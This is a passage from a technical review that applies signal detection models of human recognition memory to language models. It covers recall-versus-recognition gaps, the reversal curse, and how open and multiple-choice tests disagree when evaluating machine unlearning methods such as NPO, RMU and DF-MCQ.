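The high-threshold model treats memory as all-or-none. A person remembers a studied word with probability p, and otherwise guesses "yes" at the same rate as for new words. For someone with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, p is about 0.40. If this person guessed "yes" half the time, the model predicts a hit rate of 0.70, compared with 0.84 under the equal-variance model. Observed recognition ROCs are curved, which counts against the high-threshold model, but some common scores still depend on its assumption. Brady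 and colleagues point out that subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, or even using the percentage of correct answers, is valid only if memory is all-or-none.

Real curves are also usually asymmetrical, which counts against equal variance. *On using the fixed-point property of binary mixtures to discriminate among models* (Ashby, 2024) gives 0.8 as a typical z-ROC slope for recognition memory. The unequal-variance model explains this by assuming that the strength of studied words varies more than that of new ones. The slope is 0.8 if the standard deviation is 1 for new words and 1.25 for studied words. One proposed reason for the greater variation is that people learn some words better than others, which adds to the variation the words had before study.

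Yonelinas's dual-process model explains the asymmetry by adding recollection to familiarity. With probability R, a person recollects something about studying the word and confidently says "yes". Otherwise the person relies on familiarity, which follows the equal-variance model. New words produce no recollection, so in terms of the criterion the two rates are:

- P(yes | old) = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′/2 − c)
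- P(yes | new) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Suppose R is 0.3, d′ for familiarity is 1 and c is 0.5. Familiarity alone would give a hit rate of Φ(0), or 0.50. Recollection raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.65, while the false-alarm rate stays at Φ(−1), or 0.16. The ordinary formula would give a d′ of about 1.4 for these two rates. Moving the criterion to −0.5 would raise the hit rate to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate to 0.50, and the calculated d′ would fall to about 1.2. On this account, the ordinary d′ combines the two processes and changes with the criterion even when memory stays the same.

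The model also explains why some changes to an experiment affect the slope and others do not. In one of Yonelinas's calculations, raising R from 0.33 to 0.67 while keeping the d′ for familiarity at 0.42 reduced the slope from 0.79 to 0.58. When R rose to 0.50 and the d′ for familiarity rose to 0.94, the curve moved up but its slope stayed at about 0.79. In earlier experiments, longer study raised performance without changing the slope, while testing words sooner after study raised performance and lowered the slope.

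### The dispute between Yonelinas and Wixted

To test the model, Yonelinas estimated recollection and familiarity separately, then used the estimates to predict the ROC. In the first experiment, six people (one of them Yonelinas) studied pairs of short or long lists. They then had to accept words from one list and reject words from the other, as in Jacoby's inclusion and exclusion conditions. Estimated recollection was 0.56 for short lists and 0.40 for long ones, while estimated familiarity was 0.50 for both. From these estimates, the model predicted z-ROC slopes of 0.64 for short lists and 0.76 for long ones, and the observed slopes were 0.57 and 0.74.

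The predictions used the overall accept rate for each condition, not the shape of the curve, so the agreement is more impressive than a good fit after the fact. Participants also never gave a new word the highest confidence rating, as the model would predict if such ratings came mostly from recollection. But the estimates assumed that recollection and familiarity are independent, which critics of Jacoby's method dispute.

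John Wixted, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, defends the unequal-variance model in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007). He acknowledges that both models describe ROCs accurately, but argues that studies comparing them almost unanimously favour signal detection. In his account, recollection and familiarity both contribute to a graded memory signal, so no single "yes" comes purely from one or the other. Parks and Yonelinas replied in *Moving beyond pure signal-detection models* (2007).

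The dual-process model predicts a slight U shape in the z-ROC. Looking for it would be the most direct way to choose between the models, but it is hard to detect. With the earlier values (R of 0.3 and a d′ of 1 for familiarity), the dual-process model predicts hit rates of 0.52, 0.65, 0.78, 0.89 and 0.95 at the five false-alarm rates in the ratings table. An unequal-variance model with a z-ROC slope of 0.82 comes within two percentage points of all five. The standard error of a hit rate near 0.50 is five percentage points with 100 studied items, and falls below two only with more than 625. Yonelinas noted in 1994 that straight lines fitted even the dual-process model's own predicted z-ROCs very well, and that the ends of the curve often rest on few responses.

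The difference should be clearer in tests that depend heavily on recollection. In associative recognition, people have to say whether two words appeared together, so familiarity with each word does not help. Eichenbaum, Sauvage and colleagues (2008) cite a review by Parks and Yonelinas that covered 59 such conditions from 17 studies and found that a large majority of z-ROCs were U-shaped. This is evidence against a simple unequal-variance model for those tasks, but it does not establish how people recognise single words.

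Other researchers have tested whether a model fitted to one kind of test can predict another, with conflicting results. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009), in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, compared the models on both formats, and their results favoured the unequal-variance model. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, asked people to find the one new item among three. The unequal-variance model predicts that more variable memories for old items make this harder, because some old items will seem new. The dual-process model predicts that more recollection makes it easier, because people can rule out the items they recollect. Two experiments supported the dual-process prediction, and Dobbins concludes that they invalidate the unequal-variance model.

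Both models also have problems apart from how well their curves fit. Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three experiments designed to change recollection and familiarity separately, but their estimates of the two rose and fell together, which a single process explains more simply. Spanton and Berry (2020) note in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory* that nobody has verified a psychological explanation for that model's unequal variances.

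The asymmetry may not require either explanation. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* (Meyer-Grant, Kellen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normal distributions with skewed ones called Gumbel distributions. Studying a word then shifts its distribution without changing the shape, yet the ROC is still asymmetrical. *A shift representable signal detection model of recognition memory* reaches a similar result without choosing the shape in advance. The distribution it recovered from three experiments was close to Gumbel.

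The shape of an ordinary recognition ROC therefore cannot settle the dispute. Ashby suggests using response times as well. If recognition mixes two kinds of response and only the proportions vary between conditions, then any response-time distributions that cross should all cross at the same point. Ashby describes this prediction as untested. Researchers can use AUC to compare how well people discriminate without taking a side, but an estimate of R is only as credible as the dual-process model behind it.

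### Language models as signal detectors

No published study appears to have fitted these curves to unlearned models. Researchers have begun applying signal detection theory to ordinary language models, and their results show some of the difficulties a study of unlearning would face.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. Temperature is a setting that makes a model more or less likely to choose improbable words. The models answered open questions instead of judging statements. Cacioli treated correct answers as signal and incorrect ones as noise, and used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence. The resulting AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, not whether the model would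 recognise a correct answer shown to it.

In experiments on people, changing the rewards for hits and false alarms can move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli predicted that temperature would do the same in models, but it changed both the criterion and sensitivity. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set, although the models had not become more knowledgeable. On one question set, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 fell from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. A higher temperature changes which answers a model gives and spreads out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. An evaluator comparing AUCs before and after unlearning would therefore have to keep the temperature the same.

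The z-ROC slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions. On the trivia questions at a temperature of 1.0, the slopes were 0.78 for the base version of Llama 3, 0.63 for the version trained to follow instructions and 0.57 for a similarly trained Mistral model. Cacioli suggests that correct answers vary more because models know some facts well and others barely.

However, the numbers do not fit the unequal-variance model well. For base Llama 3, the slope implies that evidence for correct answers varies more than evidence for wrong ones, but the fitted ratio of spreads, 1.17, implies the opposite. Cacioli also ranks Mistral above the instruction-trained Llama on d_a, a version of d′ for unequal spreads (1.97 against 1.39), but Mistral has the lower AUC (0.71 against 0.77). If the distributions were normal, a d_a of 1.97 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.92. Cacioli warns that the estimates for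 Mistral depend on how the analysis groups the probabilities, and that AUC is more robust. The claim that Mistral discriminates better is therefore doubtful.

The choice of wrong answers mattered even more. When Cacioli compared the probabilities of correct answers with those of the models' own mistakes, d_a was close to zero in most conditions, but it rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 when random wrong answers replaced the mistakes. The correct answers were the same in both comparisons, so a recognition score means little without a description of the wrong answers used.

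Cacioli also gave the models four-option questions and converted their scores to d′. Base Llama 3 chose correctly 80.4 per cent of the time, for a d′ of 1.91. The other two models scored 97.5 and 94.5 per cent, for d′ values of 3.31 and 2.85. When accuracy is that high, small differences in it produce large differences in d′, so Cacioli recommends using harder wrong answers to lower scores to between 70 and 85 per cent.

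Dong and colleagues give the clearest evidence that training can shift a model's criterion with little change in its sensitivity. They asked 44 models yes/no questions about everyday situations, such as whether it would be wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models with a reliable estimate were reluctant to say "yes". They then added a vector to the activations of some models to make them readier to say "yes", and trained ordinary copies to imitate the altered models. In four models from three developers, this training changed the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. The questions concerned decisions to act, but unlearning also works by further training, so a fall in "yes" answers after unlearning could come from a similar shift.

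Part of a model's criterion may be a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant approval. Four models that had seemed reluctant to act turned out mostly to prefer the answer "no". A yes/no probe with only one wording cannot detect this preference.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could remember where a word had come from. Each model either received a pair of words or made up the second word, and later had to identify whether that word was its own or the user's. In the first experiment, the models identified all their own words correctly, because each word was still in the text they were processing.

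A hit here is a word that the model correctly claimed as its own. Every model's hit rate was at ceiling, so differences in d′ could reflect only false alarms, in which a model claimed the user's words. For example, when the task ran over several turns, Llama 3.3 never claimed the user's words, while the smaller of two Gemma 3 models claimed 52 per cent of them. Gemma might have been worse at telling the words apart, or readier to claim any word as its own. With the hit rate at ceiling, d′ cannot distinguish these explanations, so Ranjan and colleagues interpret it there as a measure of response bias.

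In the second experiment, the questions came after the model had been through a whole set of word pairs. Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own. The higher figure came largely from a tendency to answer that the word was the user's, rather than from good memory. Most models had a d′ near zero, although Llama 3.3 reached 2.01 with the smaller set. When the smaller Gemma model received feedback on its answers, its d′ fell to −0.95, meaning that it attributed the user's words to itself more often than it did its own. A model with no memory of the source would score about zero, so the negative score shows that Gemma could still distinguish the two kinds of word but was labelling them the wrong way round.

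## Do language models recognise facts they cannot produce?

Experiments on language models that have not undergone unlearning suggest that they often recognise facts they cannot produce, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure recall and recognition. If an unlearned model can pick the right answer from a list but cannot state it, it may therefore be premature to conclude that unlearning only suppressed the fact.

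### Recognition after a single exposure

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in the models' original training data. The recognition test was a two-option forced choice that did not require the model to answer a question. Orhan paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the model as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss. Loss measures a model's prediction error on a text and is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. For recall, the model was given the first half of a studied sentence and had to complete it.

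After one exposure, almost all the models recognised the studied sentences very accurately, even when a new sentence differed from a studied one by a single word, such as "duty" for "obligation". None came close to perfect recall after one exposure, and most needed three.

Orhan then trained one of the models, GPT-J, on news articles. Recall of the blog sentences dropped steeply within about ten training updates and then declined slowly. Recognition mostly survived, except in tests where the model had to prefer studied strings of random words or characters to new ordinary sentences, which the news articles were making more probable. The model could still tell studied random words from unstudied ones, so scores on those tests fell because the alternatives were ordinary sentences, not because the model had completely forgotten the strings.

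Like a cloze item that repeats a training sentence, these tests measure memory for exact wording.

### Scoring generation and verification

Davidson and colleagues tested memory for facts. They use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between a model's ability to produce facts and its ability to judge them. Generation corresponds to a recall probe and verification to a yes/no recognition probe.

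Their measure of generation, U_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer to an open question. Their measure of verification depends on how often people propose wrong answers:

U_V = (1 − α) × P(yes | true statement) + α × P(no | false statement)

Here α is the proportion of proposals that are wrong. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which reduces that model's score to zero.

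In their experiments they set α to 0.5, which makes U_V the balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the proportion of false statements the model rejects. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, as does one that always answers "no" or answers at random. Accepting false statements lowers this score but not the hit rate. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models lists of facts in the prompt. Hit rates stayed near the maximum while the models increasingly accepted false recombinations of the same facts. Davidson and colleagues also asked whether each answer was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect, to limit the effect of a tendency to agree.

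### Learning, keeping and updating invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts in six categories, such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten paraphrased training sentences for each fact. They used two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements, so it included none of the test questions.

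The models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could judge statements about facts like the Hoibalbali cure well above chance while almost never producing the answers. This gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but it persisted throughout training in the smaller Phi-4 model. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, stayed close to its level before training, so the models had not simply begun to link the invented names with everything.

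In the second phase, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' accuracy at generating the invented facts collapsed, while their accuracy at verifying them fell more gradually and levelled off at a much higher level. Verification accuracy stayed higher in larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the facts.

Unlearning is also a form of further training, so when a model loses recall but keeps recognition, the cause may be the method's effect on the targeted facts or only an effect that almost any further training would have had. Comparing the model with a copy of the original given the same amount of unrelated training would help to separate the two.

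In the third phase, every training sentence about a fact gave a new answer in place of the old one. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong. They did not test unlearning, but a model trained to give a substitute reply might also keep confirming the original answer.

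A weaker version of the effect appeared in commercial models. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later.

Nobody outside the companies can control what these models learn, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts that receive different amounts of coverage, using closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify the least covered facts. They could verify but not generate facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with still more. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected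 88 per cent of wrong ones.

Davidson and colleagues cite work by Yuda Song and others that found no gap when a Qwen 2 model answered questions from a standard factual benchmark. They suggest that such benchmarks contain well-covered facts, for which both abilities have already reached their limit. This explanation fits their own results, but they did not test it on that benchmark.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

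Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models. They tested each fact in several ways, as in this example about a Scottish band:

| Task | What the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
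| Reversed question | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | A direct or reversed question with four options | The matching option |

Calderon and colleagues define a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that include the original Wikipedia context: the completion task or a question placed after the same text. They define a fact as known if the model passes all four open questions, two direct and two reversed. The model answered each item eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The distinction between encoded and known facts is close to the one Tulving and Pearlstone drew between available and accessible memories, with the Wikipedia text serving as a very long hint.

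By these definitions, the strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When they answered without first writing intermediate text ("thinking"), they failed to recall between 26 and 34 per cent. Facts from rarely visited pages were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of them, compared with 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages. Of the facts it encoded, it knew 63.3 per cent of those from rarely visited pages and 84.6 per cent of those from popular pages.

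The difference between encoding and knowledge comes partly from the definitions, because a model needs one success out of two for encoding and four out of four for knowledge. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each item, whatever its type, it would encode 99 per cent of the facts but know only 66 per cent, even though recall was no harder for it than completion. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the problem. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. This is a fairer indication of the added difficulty of recall than the figure of 26 to 34 per cent, which also reflects the definitions.

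The long context might also let a model infer an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing facts that would be hard to guess and switching off thinking in the encoding tasks.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and no more than about 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps models find stored answers. They acknowledge that a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out, but the questions did not require several steps of reasoning.

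In the models trained to think, thinking also made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts, which suggests that the improvement did not come merely from more varied answers that were sometimes right by luck. The open-weight Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, did show the pattern expected from luck: they were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right every time.

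In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with such simple questions. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance of at least one correct answer in every model on both sets of questions.

To separate the effect of extra computation from that of useful content, one experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from being in reasoning mode. But the filler never matched real reasoning, and beyond a certain length it made performance worse.

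The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. The model had in effect generated its own hints, which worked like the category names that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

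Davidson and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed generation. This is consistent with the other results, because models already do some reasoning at low effort. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not do their best reasoning for recall unless prompted or trained to. An evaluator who tested the original model with reasoning and the unlearned one without it could therefore mistake the difference in recall for forgetting.

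### Recognising facts in reverse

Models have particular trouble recalling a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a small GPT-3 model learned descriptions of people followed by their names. It answered correctly 99.9 per cent of the time when the test kept that order and 0.0 per cent when it was reversed. Models had almost no trouble reversing a statement that was in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

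Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of this with Wikipedia facts. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and reversed questions about 74 per cent. In multiple choice, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

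In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test using invented people. They fine-tuned six chat models on sentences that put the name first for some people and the description first for others. The table gives the range of scores across the models. The open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions.

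| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

When training had put the name before the description, the models could hardly ever produce the name from the description but usually chose it from four options. The result was reversed when the description came first. For example, the models could name the composer of the invented symphony "Abyssal Melodies" when asked an open question, but did little or no better than chance at picking his name from a list of options. Humans, similarly, can fail to recognise words they are able to recall. A multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that the models had learned nothing about the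 people whose descriptions came first.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an option. The models usually started from a name, even when the question gave only a description. This works after name-first training, because a model can recall what it learned about each person in the options and compare it with the question. After description-first training, a model cannot recall the descriptions from the names. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony and chose him, although its training text said the composer was Uriah Hawthorne.

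These results suggest that Calderon's models may have succeeded on reversed multiple-choice questions because the options let them recall the fact in its original direction, without any association in the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that even when a change in training enabled models to answer reversed questions, their internal representations of the two directions remained far apart, as if they had stored two separate facts. If so, unlearning a fact in one direction might leave it intact in the other.

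### Is the gap only guessing?

Although human recognition data count against the high-threshold model, it offers a rough check on how much lucky guesses contribute to recognition scores. If a model knows a proportion p of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/m. Solving for p in some of the published results gives:

| Test | Recall | Recognition | Chance | Recognition after correction |
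|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, average of three datasets | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, average of three datasets | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| GPT 5.4, basketball scores around 2013 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, names of invented people (name first) | 0.003 | 0.648 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Davidson and colleagues report average gaps between recognition and recall of 0.28 for GPT 5.4 and 0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but guessing could explain almost all of both gaps. The largest gap they report at low reasoning effort, 0.39, is for GPT 5.4 Nano, which verified facts less accurately than random guessing would and produced no correct answers, partly because it often declined to answer. These averages are therefore poor evidence that commercial models recognise more than they can recall.

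The basketball scores still show a gap after correction, although a model may need only a rough memory of a game to reject a score that is several points off. The evidence from invented facts is much stronger. In the experiments of Davidson and colleagues, verification rose well above chance while generation was near zero. In those of Lin and colleagues, the description-first questions served as a control, because they had the same format and drew their wrong options in the same way. Scores on them stayed near 25 per cent, so the format and the options did not reveal the answers.

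Guessing also does not explain why the difference between direct and reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice. With four options, guessing would reduce GPT-5's nine-point difference to about seven points, not eliminate or reverse it. However, wrong options that were easier to rule out in the reversed questions could have contributed. In the example about Bobby Paterson, one of the four options for the reversed question is Friends Again, which the question mentions as the other musicians' former band. A model could rule it out without knowing anything about Paterson.

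The opposite error is to score recall too strictly. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested it on general trivia. The proportion of open answers that exactly matched the expected text fell from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent, while multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed. In a sample of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, 77.3 per cent of the failures came from wordy or wrongly formatted replies. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90 per cent of the 300 answers. Unlearning can change a model's style in the same way, so an evaluator who requires an exact match could count facts as forgotten when the model still states them.

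## Do open and multiple-choice questions agree after unlearning?

Researchers who give the same unlearned models both open and multiple-choice questions find that the results often disagree. A model may fail an open question but pass a multiple-choice question about the same fact, or do the reverse. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves, because a model can choose the right answer without knowing the fact, or the wrong one despite knowing it.

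### TOFU in five new formats

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, made an early comparison by rewriting the TOFU questions in five new formats: multiple choice, cloze items, analogies, odd-one-out questions and reading comprehension, in which the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU's invented authors, tried to remove ten of them and tested the model at intervals during the process. The original Llama 2 was not trained on these authors, so it can serve as a reference.

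The table gives their results for gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Format and measure | Never trained | Fine-tuned | After 24 steps of unlearning | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question (word overlap with the expected reply) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Four options (proportion correct) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
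| Cloze (probability of the missing words) | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Open question with a passage (word overlap) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

After 24 steps, the model matched the reference on open and multiple-choice questions, but it still assigned the missing words in the cloze items almost five times the probability that the reference did. An evaluator who used only the first two formats would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

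Six steps later, the open answers were far worse than those of a model never trained on facts about the authors. The model also did badly when the answer was in the passage it was given, so it had lost more than the facts. In one published example, an unlearned Llama 2 began to list an author's books and then wrote "love" dozens of times, but it still picked the right option when the same question came with four choices.

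The multiple-choice score barely changed throughout. Fine-tuning had raised it by only six points, from 59 to 65 per cent, so there was little for unlearning to reverse. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of more than three points.

### Twelve methods, two ways of answering

Fan and colleagues applied their twelve methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on the biosecurity questions in WMDP. For each question, they recorded which option the model chose and had it write an answer. A second model judged whether the written answer entailed the correct one, meaning that the correct answer must be true if the written one is.

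NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, at 28 and 27 per cent (guessing would give 25). Their written answers differed more, as the last column shows.

| Family | Method | Written answers that entail the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.70 |
| Pushing predictions away | Gradient difference | 0.03 |
| | NPO | 0.02 |
| | SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM (variants of NPO) | 0.00 |
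| Scrambling representations | RMU | 0.16 |
| | RR (makes activations less similar to the original ones) | 0.18 |
| | RMU+LAT (adds adversarial training on activations) | 0.21 |
| | TAR (adds training to resist tampering) | 0.00 |
| Training refusals | ELM (imitates a novice in the subject) | 0.38 |
| | DPO (rewards refusals over the original answers) | 0.24 |
| | IDK+AP (refuses forget-set questions, answers others normally) | 0.07 |

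The ranking hardly changed when Fan and colleagues used a larger judge or GPT-4o-mini. They describe DPO as the best of the refusal methods on written answers, but IDK+AP has the lower score in their results.

Low scores in the last column do not necessarily mean that a model has forgotten more. On one question, the NPO and RMU models both switched from the correct option, B, to D. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". Fan and colleagues examined the scores that each model gave to the four letters and found that the two had made the same wrong choice for different reasons. NPO had pushed all four scores to similarly low values, and the tokens it now favoured were meaningless. RMU had kept the scores closer to their original pattern but changed their order.

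The written test also partly tested recognition, because the prompt still listed the four options and gave two worked examples of copying one out, as in "C. tiger". A model that copied out an option at random would score about 0.25. RMU scored 0.16, which is below that level, so the gap between RMU and NPO may reflect how often each model wrote a coherent answer rather than how much each one knew. Of the twelve methods, only ELM left a score clearly above guessing.

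Other tests support this reading. NPO did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving maths problems. Some of the damage also showed up in multiple choice: on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, NPO scored 46 per cent and RMU 60. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as comparable on multiple-choice tests of general ability.

### Scientific claims in four formats

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether forgetting carries over from one question to another about the same claim. The claims came from research papers in the training data of OLMo, an open model. One claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills for English titles and worse for titles in other languages.

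The researchers wrote two questions per claim in each of four formats, then divided the questions between two sets. They unlearned one set and tested the model on both. In the assertion–reason format, the model judges whether each of two statements is true and whether the second explains the first. The fill-in-the-blank items offer two answers in brackets, so this report counts them as recognition probes.

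The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on the computer-science claims after unlearning with gradient difference and with NPO combined with training on the retain set.

| Format | Gradient difference, trained questions | Gradient difference, held-out questions | NPO, trained questions | NPO, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 1.0 |
| Assertion–reason | 50.6 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 8.8 |
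| Fill-in-the-blank | 38.6 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 27.6 |
| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Gradient difference reduced overall accuracy from 94.2 to 58.2 per cent on the trained questions, but only from 89.2 to 88.2 per cent on the held-out questions. The model had therefore learned to get particular questions wrong while keeping nearly all its other knowledge of the claims.

Paul and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions resist unlearning because they require deeper understanding. However, which formats resisted most varied by method. When they unlearned the second set with a variant of NPO, the model got 23.6 per cent of the trained fill-in-the-blank items wrong but only 11.9 per cent of the true/false ones.

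A change in how readily the models answer "true" or "false" might explain the true/false results better. In the published example, one of the two true/false items states the claim and the other contradicts it. The true/false failures that Paul and colleagues print are all true statements that the unlearned models called false. If the first set contained mainly true statements and the second mainly false ones, a model that had become more likely to answer "false" would fail the first set and pass the second. Unlearning the first set with gradient difference produced this pattern, with 68 errors out of 101 on that set and none on the second. Unlearning the second set instead reversed the pattern, with one error on the first set and 50 on the second.

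On that assumption, the first model accepted 33 of 101 true statements and none of 101 false ones. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, d′ is about 2.1 and c about 1.5. The model would still be good at telling true claims from false ones, but would have become very reluctant to accept any claim.

Other studies disagree about how far forgetting extends to new wording. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that it carried over well to reworded questions, where results differed from those on the original questions by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points. But *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned TOFU facts in English and then passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it when the same questions were in Hindi's own script. A test in only one wording or alphabet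 can therefore overestimate forgetting.

### What if the unlearning method trains on multiple choice?

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) propose a method that works directly on a model's choices. They distinguish unlearning from obfuscation, which hides a fact by adding false ones. For example, a model might learn that the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Berlin or New York but keep the link to his real birthplace, Rantzau. By their definition, an unlearned model should be as uncertain about the birthplace as a model trained without that fact. They also expect it to say it does not know.

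Their method, DF-MCQ, has the model write 20 passages about a person and generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions from them. Training then makes the model's probabilities for the options equal. The loss is:

Σ KL(P(options) ‖ equal probabilities) + Σ KL(P(options) ‖ original probabilities)

The first sum covers questions about the person, and the second covers questions about other people. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The method doesn't need the correct option to be labeled, because it removes every preference among the options.

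Sun and colleagues compared DF-MCQ with WHP+, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ten people from Wikipedia, two at a time. The DF-MCQ model tended to refuse, so in the yes/no test they told it that it had to pick one.

| Measure (%) | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
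| Open questions, word overlap with the right answer | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Open questions, refusals | 0.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| "Yes" to the right answer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| "Yes" to wrong answers absent from the WHP+ training passages | 47.7 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Correct choice from five options | 74.3 | 36.7 | 18.9 |

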